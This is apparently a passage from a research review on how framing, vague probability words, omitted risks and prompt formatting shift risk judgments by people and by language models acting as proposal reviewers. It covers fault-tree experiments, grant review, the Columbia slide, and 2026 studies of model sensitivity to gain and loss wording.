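| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students moved most of the share that belonged to the missing branches to the branches they could still see. When the starting system, ignition and mischief branches were left out, the share they gave to the battery rose from 26.4% to 43.2%.

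The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and the researchers describe them as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. The mechanics did a little better than that description suggests. With the same three branches missing, "other" should have risen by 39 percentage points among the students and 38 among the mechanics. It rose by 6 points among the students, about 16% of the correct increase, and by 16 points among the mechanics, about 40%. But only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 saw the incomplete one, so the size of their advantage is very uncertain.

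In a second study, people who saw an incomplete tree also gave a lower estimate of the chance that a car would fail to start for any reason. This result is more worrying for proposal review because it suggests that leaving a risk off the list can lower the overall estimate of danger.

Leaving out a risk changes the substance of a proposal, so a lower score for the shorter list would not always be a mistake. A reviewer who knows nothing about hospital software can't be expected to think of a type of failure that the company never mentions. Mechanics, however, know that cars have ignition systems, so the experiment tested whether people use what they already know when the document does not prompt them to. An AI reviewer also knows a great deal that a given proposal leaves out, and it too may fail to use that knowledge without a prompt.

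Fischhoff and colleagues also tested presentation more directly by showing the causes on one branch as two separate branches. People then judged those causes to be more important in total. Adding detail to the tree without changing its branches had only small effects. So if the hospital proposal lists "display errors" as one risk, splitting it into "shows the wrong patient's record" and "shows the wrong dose" might make the software seem more dangerous, even if the text under the two headings stays the same.

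Tversky and Koehler later gave a general account of such results. In *Support Theory* (1994), they argue that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description *A* has some support, *s*(*A*), which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability that *A* is true, and not the alternative *B*, is

P(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / [*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)].

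If someone unpacks *A* into parts *A*₁ and *A*₂, the parts together have at least as much support as the original description:

*s*(*A*) ≤ *s*(*A*₁) + *s*(*A*₂).

Suppose that, for one reviewer, "the software has a fault" has a support of 1 and "the software runs normally" has a support of 9. The judged chance of a fault is then 1/10, or 10%. If the proposal instead names two types of fault that together cover exactly the same faults, with supports of 0.8 and 1, the judged chance rises to 1.8/10.8, or about 17%. Unpacking "runs normally" would lower the judged chance. An author could therefore make a plan look safer by listing its benefits separately and grouping all its dangers under one heading.

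The theory also explains why "all other problems" got so little of the missing share. The phrase covers the ignition system but doesn't bring it to mind. Tversky and Koehler found that unpacking matters less when people judge frequencies than when they judge probabilities. Still, asking a reviewer how many of 100 installations would fail may not be enough, because the car experiment asked for the number of failures out of 100 and the neglect of missing branches was still large.

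The higher estimate produced by a longer list may be closer to the truth if the list reminds the reviewer of a real danger they had forgotten. The theory predicts that the two judgments will differ, but it doesn't predict which will be more accurate.

### Grant reviewers and stated risks

Grant reviewers do the work closest to that of an AI reviewer. For *Peer review*, Gallo and Schmaling (2022) recruited 605 scientists who had recently reviewed for the US National Institutes of Health or for funders with a similar process. The scientists read short summaries of invented proposals, written as if by a colleague who had studied the full application, and scored them from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor). Each reviewer scored one summary with no weaknesses and another in which the lead scientist was inexperienced, the research plan was risky, or both.

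When only the lead scientist was a concern, 65% of reviewers gave the second summary a worse overall score than the first. That share was 79% when only the plan was risky and 88% when the summary had both weaknesses. In the researchers' statistical model, the stated risks predicted overall scores more strongly than the stated strengths did. Importance and novelty had less influence on the overall score when a proposal carried risks.

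Gallo and Schmaling's design does not fully support their conclusion that risks dominate strengths in grant review. They varied the risks but kept the descriptions of novelty and facilities the same, so they did not test the effect of changing the strengths. Their statistical model's estimates are also hard to compare, because the estimate for risk describes the difference between two whole summaries and the estimate for novelty describes a single point on one criterion. The odds of a worse overall score were about 36 times higher with both risks present (95% confidence interval 8 to 154) and 2.2 times higher for each point on the novelty scale.

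Reviewers should give worse scores to proposals with real weaknesses, so most of this effect has nothing to do with presentation. But they also gave worse scores to parts of the proposal that had not changed. The research facilities scored worse in the weaker summaries, although their description was the same, and the lead scientist scored worse when only the plan was risky. One prominent risk seems to have affected the whole assessment. If AI reviewers do this too, asking them to score each criterion separately may not stop a concern about one criterion from affecting the other scores.

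The summaries also described risks more specifically than benefits. Reviewers read that "this work has high potential for translational impact", but not what the impact would be. The risky plan, by contrast, explained that side effects in the first stage would prevent the team from completing the later ones. Gallo and Schmaling suggest that this difference in detail may partly explain why risks mattered more. If so, a company that explains exactly how its software could fail may get a worse score than one that mentions only "some technical risk", even though the detailed explanation is more useful to the reviewer.

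Only 4.5% of those invited from one source and 7.7% from the other took part, and they agreed poorly with one another. The intraclass correlation was 0.15, less than half of Huang and Zhou's estimate for a single conference reviewer. Scores varied more for riskier summaries. Gallo and Schmaling expected reviewers' risk tolerance to explain some of this variation, but the personality questionnaire they used to measure it did not predict overall scores.

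### The Columbia slide

During the launch of the space shuttle Columbia in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off and hit the left wing. While the astronauts were in orbit, engineers analyzed whether the foam could have done serious damage and presented their work to NASA staff on slides. Managers concluded that the strike did not threaten the flight. The shuttle broke apart on its way home, and all seven astronauts died.

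In its *Report Volume I* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticized one of these slides in detail. Its title described the test data as indicating "conservatism", which suggested that the engineers' model tended to overstate the damage. The last line, in small type, gave the estimated volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches in the tests. The foam was 640 times larger than the test pieces, so the tests gave very little evidence of what it would do. The board warned that the position and wording of information on a slide can misrepresent its importance, and it criticized NASA's habit of using slides in place of technical papers.

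The Columbia Accident Investigation Board did not claim that the slide caused the accident. It blamed a complicated organization that hindered communication, safety staff who depended on the shuttle program for money, and managers who took past success as proof that the system was robust. Some managers also told the investigators that they could not have done anything about the damage. The board also found, in a finding reprinted by Spaceflight Now, that the information available during the mission was enough to work out what the foam had done to the wing. That finding is consistent with poor presentation of the information, but also with managers who would have dismissed a better slide.

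A single accident can't show what those managers would have decided if the 640 had been in the title. The investigators also examined this slide because the shuttle was lost. Engineers had probably shown many equally confusing slides before flights that landed safely, and nobody counted those. The case does show that trained engineers can put the decisive fact where readers are likely to miss it, even when lives depend on the review.

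A good experiment would give one group of reviewers the original slide and another group a version with the difference in size at the top. An AI reviewer that receives only extracted text would not see the small type, but it would still read the reassuring title first and the figure of 1,920 cubic inches last.

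## Gain and loss wording in tests of language models

Three teams tested language models on gain and loss wording in 2026, and their results seem to conflict. Zhang and colleagues found that wording changed a model's advice in about a third of cases. Chandramouli and Gernand, in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, found that wording shifted choices by as much as 79 percentage points, but usually by much less once the models had read more about the options. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, found that it hardly affected reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. But the teams changed different things and counted different things as a response.

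### Advice about one plan

Zhang and colleagues' 240 scenarios each describe someone considering a serious step in health care, finance, education and careers, or law. GPT-5 drafted the scenarios, and the researchers selected and revised them. In one, a person is considering putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it will not. A neutral version states the estimated probability of a positive outcome. Each scenario appears with four chances of success (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%) in all three wordings, for a total of 2,880 prompts.

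Every prompt includes the question "What should I do?" The model answers yes, no or uncertain, and rates the action's risk and its own confidence from 1 to 5. The prompts use attribute framing, because there is only one option, though Zhang and colleagues call it gain-loss framing.

Across seven models, the two wordings produced different recommendations in 2,153 of 6,644 complete sets, or 32.4%. Only 42 sets (0.63%) went from yes to no or back:

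| Change from gain to loss wording | Sets |
|---|---|
| Uncertain to no | 1,301 |
| Yes to uncertain | 681 |
| No to uncertain, or uncertain to yes | 129 |
| Between yes and no | 42 |
| No change | 4,491 |

Loss wording made the advice less favorable in at least 92% of the sets that changed. This imbalance helps to rule out the possibility that models react to any rewording, whether or not it changes the frame. Randomness can't account for the result either, because the advice changed about 7% of the time when the same wording was repeated, compared with 34% across wordings.

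Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, measured how large that reaction can be. They gave three small open models moral, medical, legal and personal dilemmas, and found that a plain paraphrase changed between 11% and 23% of decisions on average, depending on the model and which part of the text they rewrote. Such a reaction should shift answers in both directions about equally. If it did so in Zhang and colleagues' data, the 129 moves toward more favorable advice would cancel 129 of the 1,982 moves away from it. That would still leave most of the effect, 1,853 sets or 28%.

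Hwang and colleagues also rewrote the options in vivid language, which changed no more decisions than paraphrasing them did. In contrast, vivid descriptions of violence made some forensic psychologists more cautious.

The models in Zhang and colleagues' study varied widely in how often they changed their recommendations. GPT-4o-mini did so in 63.3% of sets and Qwen3-VL-235B in 21.6%. Without GPT-4o-mini, the average falls to about 27%. GPT-5 (33.4%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (32.6%) did no better than GPT-4.1-mini (29.2%), so the more capable models were not reliably more consistent.

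Loss wording also raised the risk score in all seven models, by an average of 0.285 points. Three people who did not know which wording each model had read rated the responses to loss wording as presenting the action as riskier, by 0.27 points on a similar scale.

The effect on the score shrank as the chance of success rose, from an increase of 0.535 points at 20% to 0.287 at 40%, 0.209 at 60% and 0.109 at 80%. The models' confidence followed a similar pattern, rising by 0.794 points under loss wording at a 20% chance of success and falling slightly at 80%. A model may be undecided when told that success is 20% likely but say no when told that failure is 80% likely, which would also explain why "uncertain to no" was the most common change.

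These results suggest that describing the hospital software with "3% had a fault" would raise its risk score only slightly. However, the lowest failure rate in the study was 20%, and nobody has shown that the trend continues below it. The scenarios also never describe what failure would involve, whereas a software fault in a hospital could hurt someone. Charts that show only the people harmed have the opposite pattern, affecting human readers most when the risk is small. A reviewer that handles the wording of a 3% failure rate well might therefore still overreact to a chart of the failures.

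Measuring only risk scores would have missed much of the effect of wording on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its average score rose by only 0.143 points, but it changed its recommendation in nearly a third of sets. Its stated confidence differed between the two wordings by 1.57 points on average, more than twice the difference for any other model. Wording mostly affected whether the model committed to an answer.

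Some of these changes may be reasonable, because a person who asks about a 40% chance of failure may be hinting at doubts, while a company seeking approval is not. If models can tell the difference, they should respond less to wording in proposals than in requests for advice. Zhang and colleagues' study could not test this because it included no proposals.

### Choosing between a sure outcome and a gamble

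Chandramouli and Gernand studied risky-choice framing with four scenarios, each of which puts 600 people, $600,000, 600 pieces of equipment or 600 hectares of forest at risk. The safe option saves a third for certain. The gamble saves everything or nothing, and its chance of success is one in three in two scenarios and somewhere between 10% and 50% in the other two. The researchers wrote each scenario in both gain and loss wording. In the outbreak scenario, the safe option is described as either 200 people being saved or 400 people dying.

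Before choosing, a model could open up to two, three or four of seven information cards, covering cost, benefits, timing, reliability, the worst case, side effects and who is affected. In another condition it chose without any cards. Six models made 11,519 choices, all without a reasoning step. The framing gap is how much more often, in percentage points, a model played safe when it read about gains than when it read about losses:

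| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |

Without cards, every model gambled more under loss wording than under gain wording, as people do. With cards, 17 of the 18 gaps between the two wordings were smaller than the same model's gap without cards. Chandramouli and Gernand had decided in advance to treat a gap as negligible only if its whole 95% confidence interval lay within 10 points of zero. Two of the 18 gaps met that standard, those for GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two.

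The cards were not neutral, so the result may not mean that a model with more information relies less on wording. In the outbreak scenario, the safe program works immediately and has mild, well-known side effects, while the gamble takes about two more weeks and has unknown ones. Only the benefits card favors the gamble. The models mostly opened the cards on reliability and the worst case, which stress the gamble's uncertainty and what happens if it fails.

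Reasons to play safe can shrink the gap between results under gain and loss wording without making a model less sensitive to wording. With no cards, GPT-4.1 took the safe option 100% of the time under gain wording and 38% under loss wording. Because the gain figure was already at its maximum, a push toward safety could raise only the loss figure, which would narrow the gap.

Something like this seems to have happened with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Including the paraphrased scenarios, its gap fell from 30 points with no cards to 8 with four. But in a regression on the odds of a safe choice, which do not flatten out near 100%, loss wording had the same estimated effect with or without the cards, cutting the odds to about an eighth of their level under gain wording.

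The cards also supplied the wording that a scenario left out. The benefits card describes what each option saves and the worst-case card describes what it loses, so a model that opened both got the outcomes in both frames. This resembles canonicalization, which states the favorable and unfavorable probabilities together. The prompts also differed, since models answered in two steps with cards and in one step without them. That could explain part of the drop in the gap between no cards and two cards, but it can't explain the rise from two cards to four, when GPT-4o-mini's gap went from 36 points to 66 and Qwen3's from 2 to 10.

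For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, almost all of the gap that remained with cards came from the scenario in which "400 people will die for certain". The models chose the safe program in 73% and 66% of those runs, compared with at least 96% in every other scenario. Chandramouli and Gernand suggest that the models may recognize the famous disease problem or be reacting to the mention of deaths. They add that the two versions may not be exact complements, since "200 people are saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400.

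The researchers also tested two paraphrases of each original scenario, keeping the numbers and the frame the same. Without cards, the gap varied by 7 to 50 points across the three versions, depending on the model. A figure such as 79 points therefore describes a model's response to particular sentences, and different wording could produce a very different figure.

The study also included 198 students, who made 792 decisions. When they had opened at most one card, they chose the safe option in 69% of decisions with gain wording and 49% with loss wording. When they had opened more, the two rates did not clearly differ. This looks like the pattern in the models, but the students saw the outbreak and the reserve fund only as gains and the storm and the wildfire only as losses, and the gain scenarios always came first. Whatever the wording, students may have gambled more with municipal equipment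 than with human lives, or gambled more as they grew tired.

The comparison also cannot show that the cards helped. Students chose how many to open, and those who opened four may already have been more careful decision-makers. Students also opened fewer cards in the loss scenarios, so the groups differ in their mix of scenarios as well as in how much the students had read.

An AI reviewer with a complete proposal is more like a model with cards than one without them. But the cards mostly contained arguments against the gamble, whereas a company's proposal will mostly contain arguments for its own plan. If the hospital proposal describes the usual recovery method as losing 400 of the 600 locked records, the rest of the document will probably give more reasons to try the new tool. Reading the rest could therefore leave the effect of the loss wording in place or strengthen it.

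### Reasoning and conversational models

Ge and colleagues tested 20 models and 360 people on three pairs of simple gambles. In one pair, option A has an 80% chance of paying 5,000 and option B pays 3,500 for certain. The loss version turns the payments into losses of the same size. They also reversed the order of the options and varied whether the model had to explain its choice. Their benchmark for rational behavior was an agent that always picks the higher expected payoff.

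The choices of the reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of the payoff-maximizing agent. The correlations were below 0.5 for the conversational models, which answer directly (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5). People's choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with the agent's, which may be partly because the researchers based their gambles on classic problems where people don't maximize expected payoff.

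Reasoning models made nearly the same choices whichever option came first, but the order strongly influenced conversational models. Swapping the labels A and B changes neither gamble, so this is good evidence about the effect of presentation.

Training for mathematical reasoning seems to explain the difference between the conversational and reasoning models. Some open models come in both an ordinary and a reasoning version, which allowed a fairly direct comparison. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like the conversational models, and its mathematical version behaved like the reasoning models. Ge and colleagues saw the same difference in a larger Qwen model and in Olmo 3. They found that the later stages of training had no systematic effect within the Olmo family, so they suggested that the difference arises in the first round of fine-tuning on worked examples.

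Asking for an explanation changed choices too. A one-sentence explanation moved most models closer to the payoff-maximizing agent, but a mathematical one often moved conversational models part of the way back. More than half of the reasoning models hardly changed. An AI reviewer that must justify its score may therefore score a proposal differently from one that only returns a number, although this experiment used choices between gambles, not scores.

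Ge and colleagues also report that reasoning models were insensitive to gain and loss framing, and that conversational models were more sensitive to it than people were. This result is much harder to interpret, because losing 3,500 is a different outcome from gaining 3,500, not the same outcome in different words. A sensible decision-maker can therefore answer the two versions differently.

The researchers allowed for this in their measure of frame consistency. If *p* is the share of choices that go to a given option, then

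frame consistency = 1 − average of |*p*(gain) − (1 − *p*(loss))|.

With gains, the 80% chance of 5,000 is worth 4,000 on average and beats a certain 3,500. With losses, it costs 4,000 on average and is worse than a certain loss of 3,500. An agent that maximizes its expected payoff should therefore gamble in the first case and refuse in the second, and the formula gives it a perfect score for switching. But it gives the same score to some very different decision-makers:

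| Decision-maker | Gambles with gains | Gambles with losses | Frame consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes expected payoff | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Avoids risk with gains, seeks it with losses | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Always gambles | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The second row shows the behavior that prospect theory predicts for people and that the disease problem made famous. A group of people who followed it perfectly would look completely immune to framing on this measure. Choosing almost at random also makes people look less affected by framing, as the coin shows. When Ge and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to people's choices, it described their decisions about losses as close to random, though with a very wide margin of error. The finding that framing moved people less than conversational models may be due in large part to the formula.

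The result for reasoning models is sounder, since their high correlation with the payoff-maximizing agent rules out random choice. They worked out the expected payoffs and followed them for both gains and losses. This shows that they can calculate, but not that they would give the same answer to two descriptions of the same outcome, because the experiment didn't test that.

### Stated odds and records of past outcomes

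A proposal can state that software fails 3% of the time, or it can list the result of each trial. Ge and colleagues compared these two forms of evidence by giving each model either the odds of a gamble or a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. They call the difference in behavior the description-history gap, which gives the paper its title.

When given a list, all the leading models made choices less like those of the payoff-maximizing agent. The change was moderate for reasoning models and large for conversational ones. Among smaller open models, even most of those trained to reason changed a great deal. People, by contrast, came closer to maximizing their payoff when given a list.

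Part of this gap comes from sampling error rather than faulty judgment. The paper's example list, drawn from a gamble with a 70% chance of paying $100, has 15 payments of $100 and 5 of nothing, so someone who reads only the list would estimate 75%. An outcome with a 10% probability is missing from about 12% of lists of 20 (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). One of the gamble pairs compares a 33% chance with a 34% chance, and 100 payoffs are too few to distinguish them reliably.

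Models tended to behave more like the payoff-maximizing agent when given 100 payoffs than when given 20. This fits the idea that the short samples misled them. Limited room in the model's input is an unlikely cause, because it would have made the longer lists harder to use.

The comparison would be fairer for the hospital software. A list of 100 trials with exactly three failures contains at least as much information as the sentence "the software failed in 3 of 100 trials". If an AI reviewer scores the two differently, it may have miscounted the failures, but sampling error can't be the reason.

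### Why the results differ

The three studies measured responses to different changes:

| Study | What differs between the two versions | Effect of the loss version |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The chance that one plan will succeed, or that it will not | Less favorable advice and higher risk scores |
| Chandramouli and Gernand | What is kept or lost, in a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble | More gambling |
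| Ge and colleagues | Whether the payoffs are gains or losses | Reasoning models switch roughly as expected payoff requires; conversational models often do not |

A higher risk score counts against a risky plan, while a greater willingness to gamble counts in its favor, as in the experiments with people. Averaging the results of both kinds of test could therefore give a figure near zero even if both effects are large.

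The results for reasoning models still conflict. Gemini 2.5 Pro was stable in Ge and colleagues' study but changed its recommendation in 32.6% of Zhang and colleagues' sets. The obvious explanation is that a model can calculate an answer to the gambles but not to the advice cases. The startup scenario gives a 60% chance of a positive outcome but leaves out how much the investor could gain or lose. If success turned the $8,000 into $20,000 and failure lost it all, the investment would be worth $12,000 on average, and a model that calculated this would get the same figure from either wording. Without the payoffs, a model can't calculate the average, so the wording can influence its answer more.

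*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) offers some support for this. The study tested for six biases using 30 short management scenarios that call for judgment more than calculation. It compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts, or with the same model when its reasoning was switched off. Across 12,350 calls, the reasoning models were no less biased. Their bias scores were 0.031 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference small enough to be chance. Two of the reasoning models, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, are among the models that Ge and colleagues found insensitive to framing.

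Framing shifted the answers of all seven of Kraishan's models, by an average of 0.336, but in the opposite direction to the usual human effect. The benchmark that supplied the scenarios had originally found models moving in the human direction, and Kraishan could not explain the difference. Only five of the scenarios dealt with framing, and GPT-5.1 reasoned very little, using about 117 tokens per answer. Kraishan cites an earlier study by Knipper and colleagues in which DeepSeek-R1 was more resistant to framing than other models. The results give reason to doubt that reasoning protects a model from framing when it has nothing to calculate, but the direction of the effect needs replication.

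Other evidence suggests the missing calculation isn't the whole explanation. In a smaller test with 32 scenarios, Zhang and colleagues rewrote the prompts in a conversational style. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its recommendation in only 14.1% of comparisons, although the cases still had no calculable answer. Some of the drop may come from the choice of scenarios. Even so, a model's sensitivity to framing seems to depend on how the rest of the prompt is written.

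The possible answers also differed. Ge and colleagues made models choose A or B, while Zhang and colleagues let them answer yes, no or "uncertain". Gemini 2.5 Pro switched directly between yes and no in 0.21% of sets, so nearly all of its changes were to or from "uncertain". If it had been forced to choose yes or no, some of these changes would probably have disappeared and others would have become reversals.

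Two experiments would help settle the question. One would add payoffs to the advice cases to test whether reasoning models stop responding to the wording. The other would give reasoning models a choice between two options with the same expected outcome, so that calculation favors neither. Chandramouli and Gernand included two such scenarios but tested no reasoning models.

Until someone runs those tests, the advice cases are a better guide to proposal review than the gambles. The hospital proposal gives the software's failure rate but not how much harm each failure would do, so a reviewer can't calculate the expected harm. Most proposals have similar gaps, so a reasoning model's skill with gambles is weak evidence that it would judge proposals consistently.

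### Leading questions

Researchers also use "framing" to describe questions that suggest an answer. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on 594 cases from law, finance and medicine. In the multiple-choice part, models were right 55–62% of the time when the question was neutral. Accuracy rose to 70–90% when the question named the correct answer, and was 48–62% when it named a wrong one. In the yes-or-no part, the researchers asked more than 50 versions of the question about each case, and no model answered every version correctly for any case.

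The effect was smaller in *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026), which dealt with medical treatments. Phrasing the question positively or negatively lowered agreement about the direction of the evidence from 76.1% to 71.5% for technical questions, and by a similar amount for questions in plain language.

These questions have correct answers, so a model that follows the hint to a wrong answer has made an error. The hint also comes from the person asking, not from the document under review. In proposal review, it would usually be in the instructions, where "This plan is safe, correct?" might produce a lower risk score than "How risky is this plan?" for the same proposal.

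## Number formats, order and page appearance in tests of language models

People's judgments of risk depend not only on gain and loss wording but also on number formats, vague words, the way a list divides up hazards, and charts that leave out everyone who was not harmed. The evidence that language models respond the same way is patchy. Researchers have tested how models interpret words like "unlikely", but much of the other work measures whether a model answers questions correctly, which reveals little about how it would rate a plan's risk.

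### Percentages, frequencies and denominators

Switching between "3%" and "3 in 100" made no clear difference to how the public judged risk, but it did for forensic clinicians. The size of the numbers in a frequency may also matter. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people see "1 in 20" as less risky than "10 in 200". This seems to conflict with the finding by Ancker and colleagues that "1 in X" sounds worse than the same risk out of 100. For the hospital software, the first finding suggests that "30 in 1,000" is the most alarming version, while the second suggests "1 in 33".

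Repeated searches found no test of either effect on language models' risk judgments. Such a test would take few resources to run, but its wording could confound the results. "3 of 100 trials failed" and "30 of 1,000 trials failed" provide different amounts of evidence, so a model could reasonably treat them differently. Wording the rates as forecasts ("3 in every 100 installations will fail") avoids this problem.

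The closest study is about arithmetic. Araya (2025), in *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases*, gave models a children's puzzle about a hidden card. The card is next to a cat 90% of the time. The cat lies 20% of the time when the card is next to it and 10% of the time when it is not. The cat says the card is not next to it. The probability that the card is there anyway is easy to find by counting cases. Out of 100 cases, the card is next to the cat in 90, and the cat lies in 18 of those. In the other 10, the cat truthfully denies having the card next to it 9 times. So the card is next to the cat in 18 of the 27 cases where the cat denies it.

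The models did not count cases unless the prompt suggested it, and even then they did so inconsistently. People, by contrast, find such problems easier with counts. But a model that tends to calculate with percentages might still give "3 in 100" a higher risk score than "3%".

### Words for probabilities

The best study of verbal probability terms is *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026). It asked 19 models to assign a probability from 0 to 100 to each of eleven expressions, ranging from "impossible" to "certain". Each model answered ten times per expression. The study compared the averages with norms that Mosteller and Youtz compiled from 20 studies of people.

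The models ranked the words in the same order as people do, and nearly always gave the expected numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most of the other words somewhat higher numbers than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among models and 37 among people. The human average is misleading, because some people take "possible" to mean almost no chance and others about 50%. If a proposal calls a fault "possible", a typical model may read that as about a 50% chance.

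Petridis and colleagues also checked whether opposites add up to 100, as they would if "likely" meant 80% and "unlikely" meant 20%. They usually add up to less. This has an odd consequence for framing. If "likely" and "unlikely" together make 85, then "failure is unlikely" implies a chance of success 15 points higher than "success is likely" does. The same calculation for each pair gives:

| Wording about success | Wording about failure | Extra chance of success implied by the second wording: people | Models |
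|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Unlikely | 15 points | 4.3 points |
| Probable | Improbable | 16 points | 8.8 points |
| Very likely | Very unlikely | 7 points | 4.3 points |
| Certain | Impossible | 2 points | 0.1 points |

A proposal that uses numbers usually looks better when it states the success rate. If it uses words instead, the company might do better to write that a fault is unlikely. On average, models seem less swayed by this than people, but they varied a lot. The standard deviation across models was 5.4 points for "likely" and "unlikely", which is larger than the average gap. The table also covers only words shown in isolation, and a model might treat whole sentences differently.

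Models gave higher numbers than people did to both positive words and negative words such as "unlikely". The additional shift for negative words averaged 2.1 points, with a median of 0.9, and was not significant when the models also had to explain their answers. Petridis and colleagues call it suggestive, though the paper's abstract makes the stronger claim of a systematic upward bias for negative words.

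Asking for an explanation made each model more consistent with itself but made the models disagree more with each other. In another test, models turned a random number into a word and, in a separate query, turned that word back into a number. Most ended up close to the original number, but a few did no better than chance. In early trials, some models read the scale backwards, giving higher numbers to less likely events, so the researchers stated the scale's direction in the prompt. Anyone who asks an AI reviewer for a risk score from 1 to 5 should probably do the same.

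The eleven words in the study did not include "common" or "rare", for which research on people gives the strongest prediction. Büchter and colleagues found that people greatly overestimate how likely side effects are when they are described with these words. The study also presented its words without an event for them to describe. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work by Belem and colleagues, which found that models rated a speaker who called a statement "likely" as more confident when the statement matched the models' own beliefs. People do this too, but much less. A model that already treats hospital software as safe might therefore read "a fault is unlikely" as a stronger claim than the company intended.

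AI reviewers also use such words in their comments. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected human ratings for 115 expressions of uncertainty and had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 use such expressions when answering questions. If the models used these expressions as people do, answers worded more confidently should have been correct more often. In seven of eight combinations of model and question set, the wording predicted correctness better than chance. The exception was GPT-4o on grade-school mathematics, where the wording predicted correctness worse than chance.

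Duan and colleagues then worked out what each word should mean for a given model by fitting the numbers that best predicted whether its answers were right. They found that models often express much less uncertainty with "possible" than people do, which fits the gap between 51 and 37. An AI reviewer that calls a serious fault "possible" may be giving a stronger warning than the reader realizes.

### One hazard or several

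In the fault-tree experiments, people judged the same causes of failure to be more likely when the diagram showed them as two branches instead of one. A search found no direct test of this effect on language models. The closest work is *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), which tested whether the probabilities given by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2 obey the rules of probability. For example, the chance of a display error must equal the chance of one that shows a wrong dose plus the chance of one that does not. The models broke rules of this kind in much the same ways as people.

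The study compares the models with the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgment. The theory holds that a person imagines a few cases, counts how many contain the event, and then adjusts the result toward a prior expectation. For an event with probability *p*, *N* imagined cases and a prior of strength *β* centered on 50%, the average judgment is

(*Np* + *β*) / (*N* + 2*β*).

With *N* = 10 and *β* = 1, the average judgment of a 3% hazard is 1.3/12, or 10.8%. If the proposal splits it into two 1.5% hazards that never occur together, the average judgment of each is 1.15/12, or 9.6%, for a total of 19.2%. The total nearly doubles, although the split brings no new danger to mind. Support theory instead attributes this effect to what the longer list brings to mind.

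When a model judged the same event repeatedly, its answers varied most for events it gave middling probabilities and least for those near 0 or 1. The Bayesian Sampler predicts this pattern, but the result falls well short of showing that models reason this way. Splitting a hazard into parts might also have no effect on an AI reviewer that gives a proposal one overall score, because it never adds up the parts.

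### Harmless changes to a prompt

Concern about how formatting affects language models began with benchmark scores. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the spacing, punctuation, capitalization and numbering around a task's text. A prompt might label its parts "Passage:" and "Answer:" in one version and "PASSAGE" and "ANSWER" in another. The researchers tried ten formats on each of 53 classification tasks, using Llama 2, Falcon and GPT-3.5, and measured the difference in accuracy between the best and worst formats.

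The median difference between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76, for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Using larger models or giving more worked examples did not remove the difference. A format that suited one model often did not suit another. Comparing the best format with the worst exaggerates the difference a typical user would see, but changing the format could also reverse which of two models scored higher.

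These models are old, and the way Sclar and colleagues scored them may have inflated the result. Their main measure used the permitted answer to which a model assigned the highest probability, rather than the answer it wrote. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that this method, like rigid programs that search the output for an answer, counts a change in how a model expresses its answer as a change in the answer itself.

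Hua and colleagues gave seven newer models the questions from six benchmarks in twelve differently worded templates. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the old scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether the answers were correct, the standard deviation fell to half a point. On a mathematics benchmark, a careful program that recognized equivalent expressions did about as well as the judging model. The old scoring therefore created much of the apparent sensitivity to wording. But Hua and colleagues did not rerun the 2023 experiments, so it is unclear how much of the original 7.5 points would remain under different scoring.

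Their own data also show that some sensitivity is real. Human annotators checked answers to 300 questions, each asked with all twelve templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence of stability, but it also means that at least one template changed the result for the other 27%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the figure was 48%. Average accuracy can hide these changes because gains on some questions cancel losses on others, just as a signed shift of zero can hide changed verdicts. A stable average is enough for a benchmark, but a company with one proposal under review cares about the result for that proposal.

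Kang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *When Format Changes Meaning*, measured changes in individual answers. They made eight versions of each question by adding or removing two spaces and by putting the labels in capitals. GPT-4o gave at least two different answers to 5–7% of the questions in three sets where it answered directly, and to 13% of a set of math problems where it reasoned first. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the figures were 9–10% and 75%. Answers to legal questions were the most inconsistent overall.

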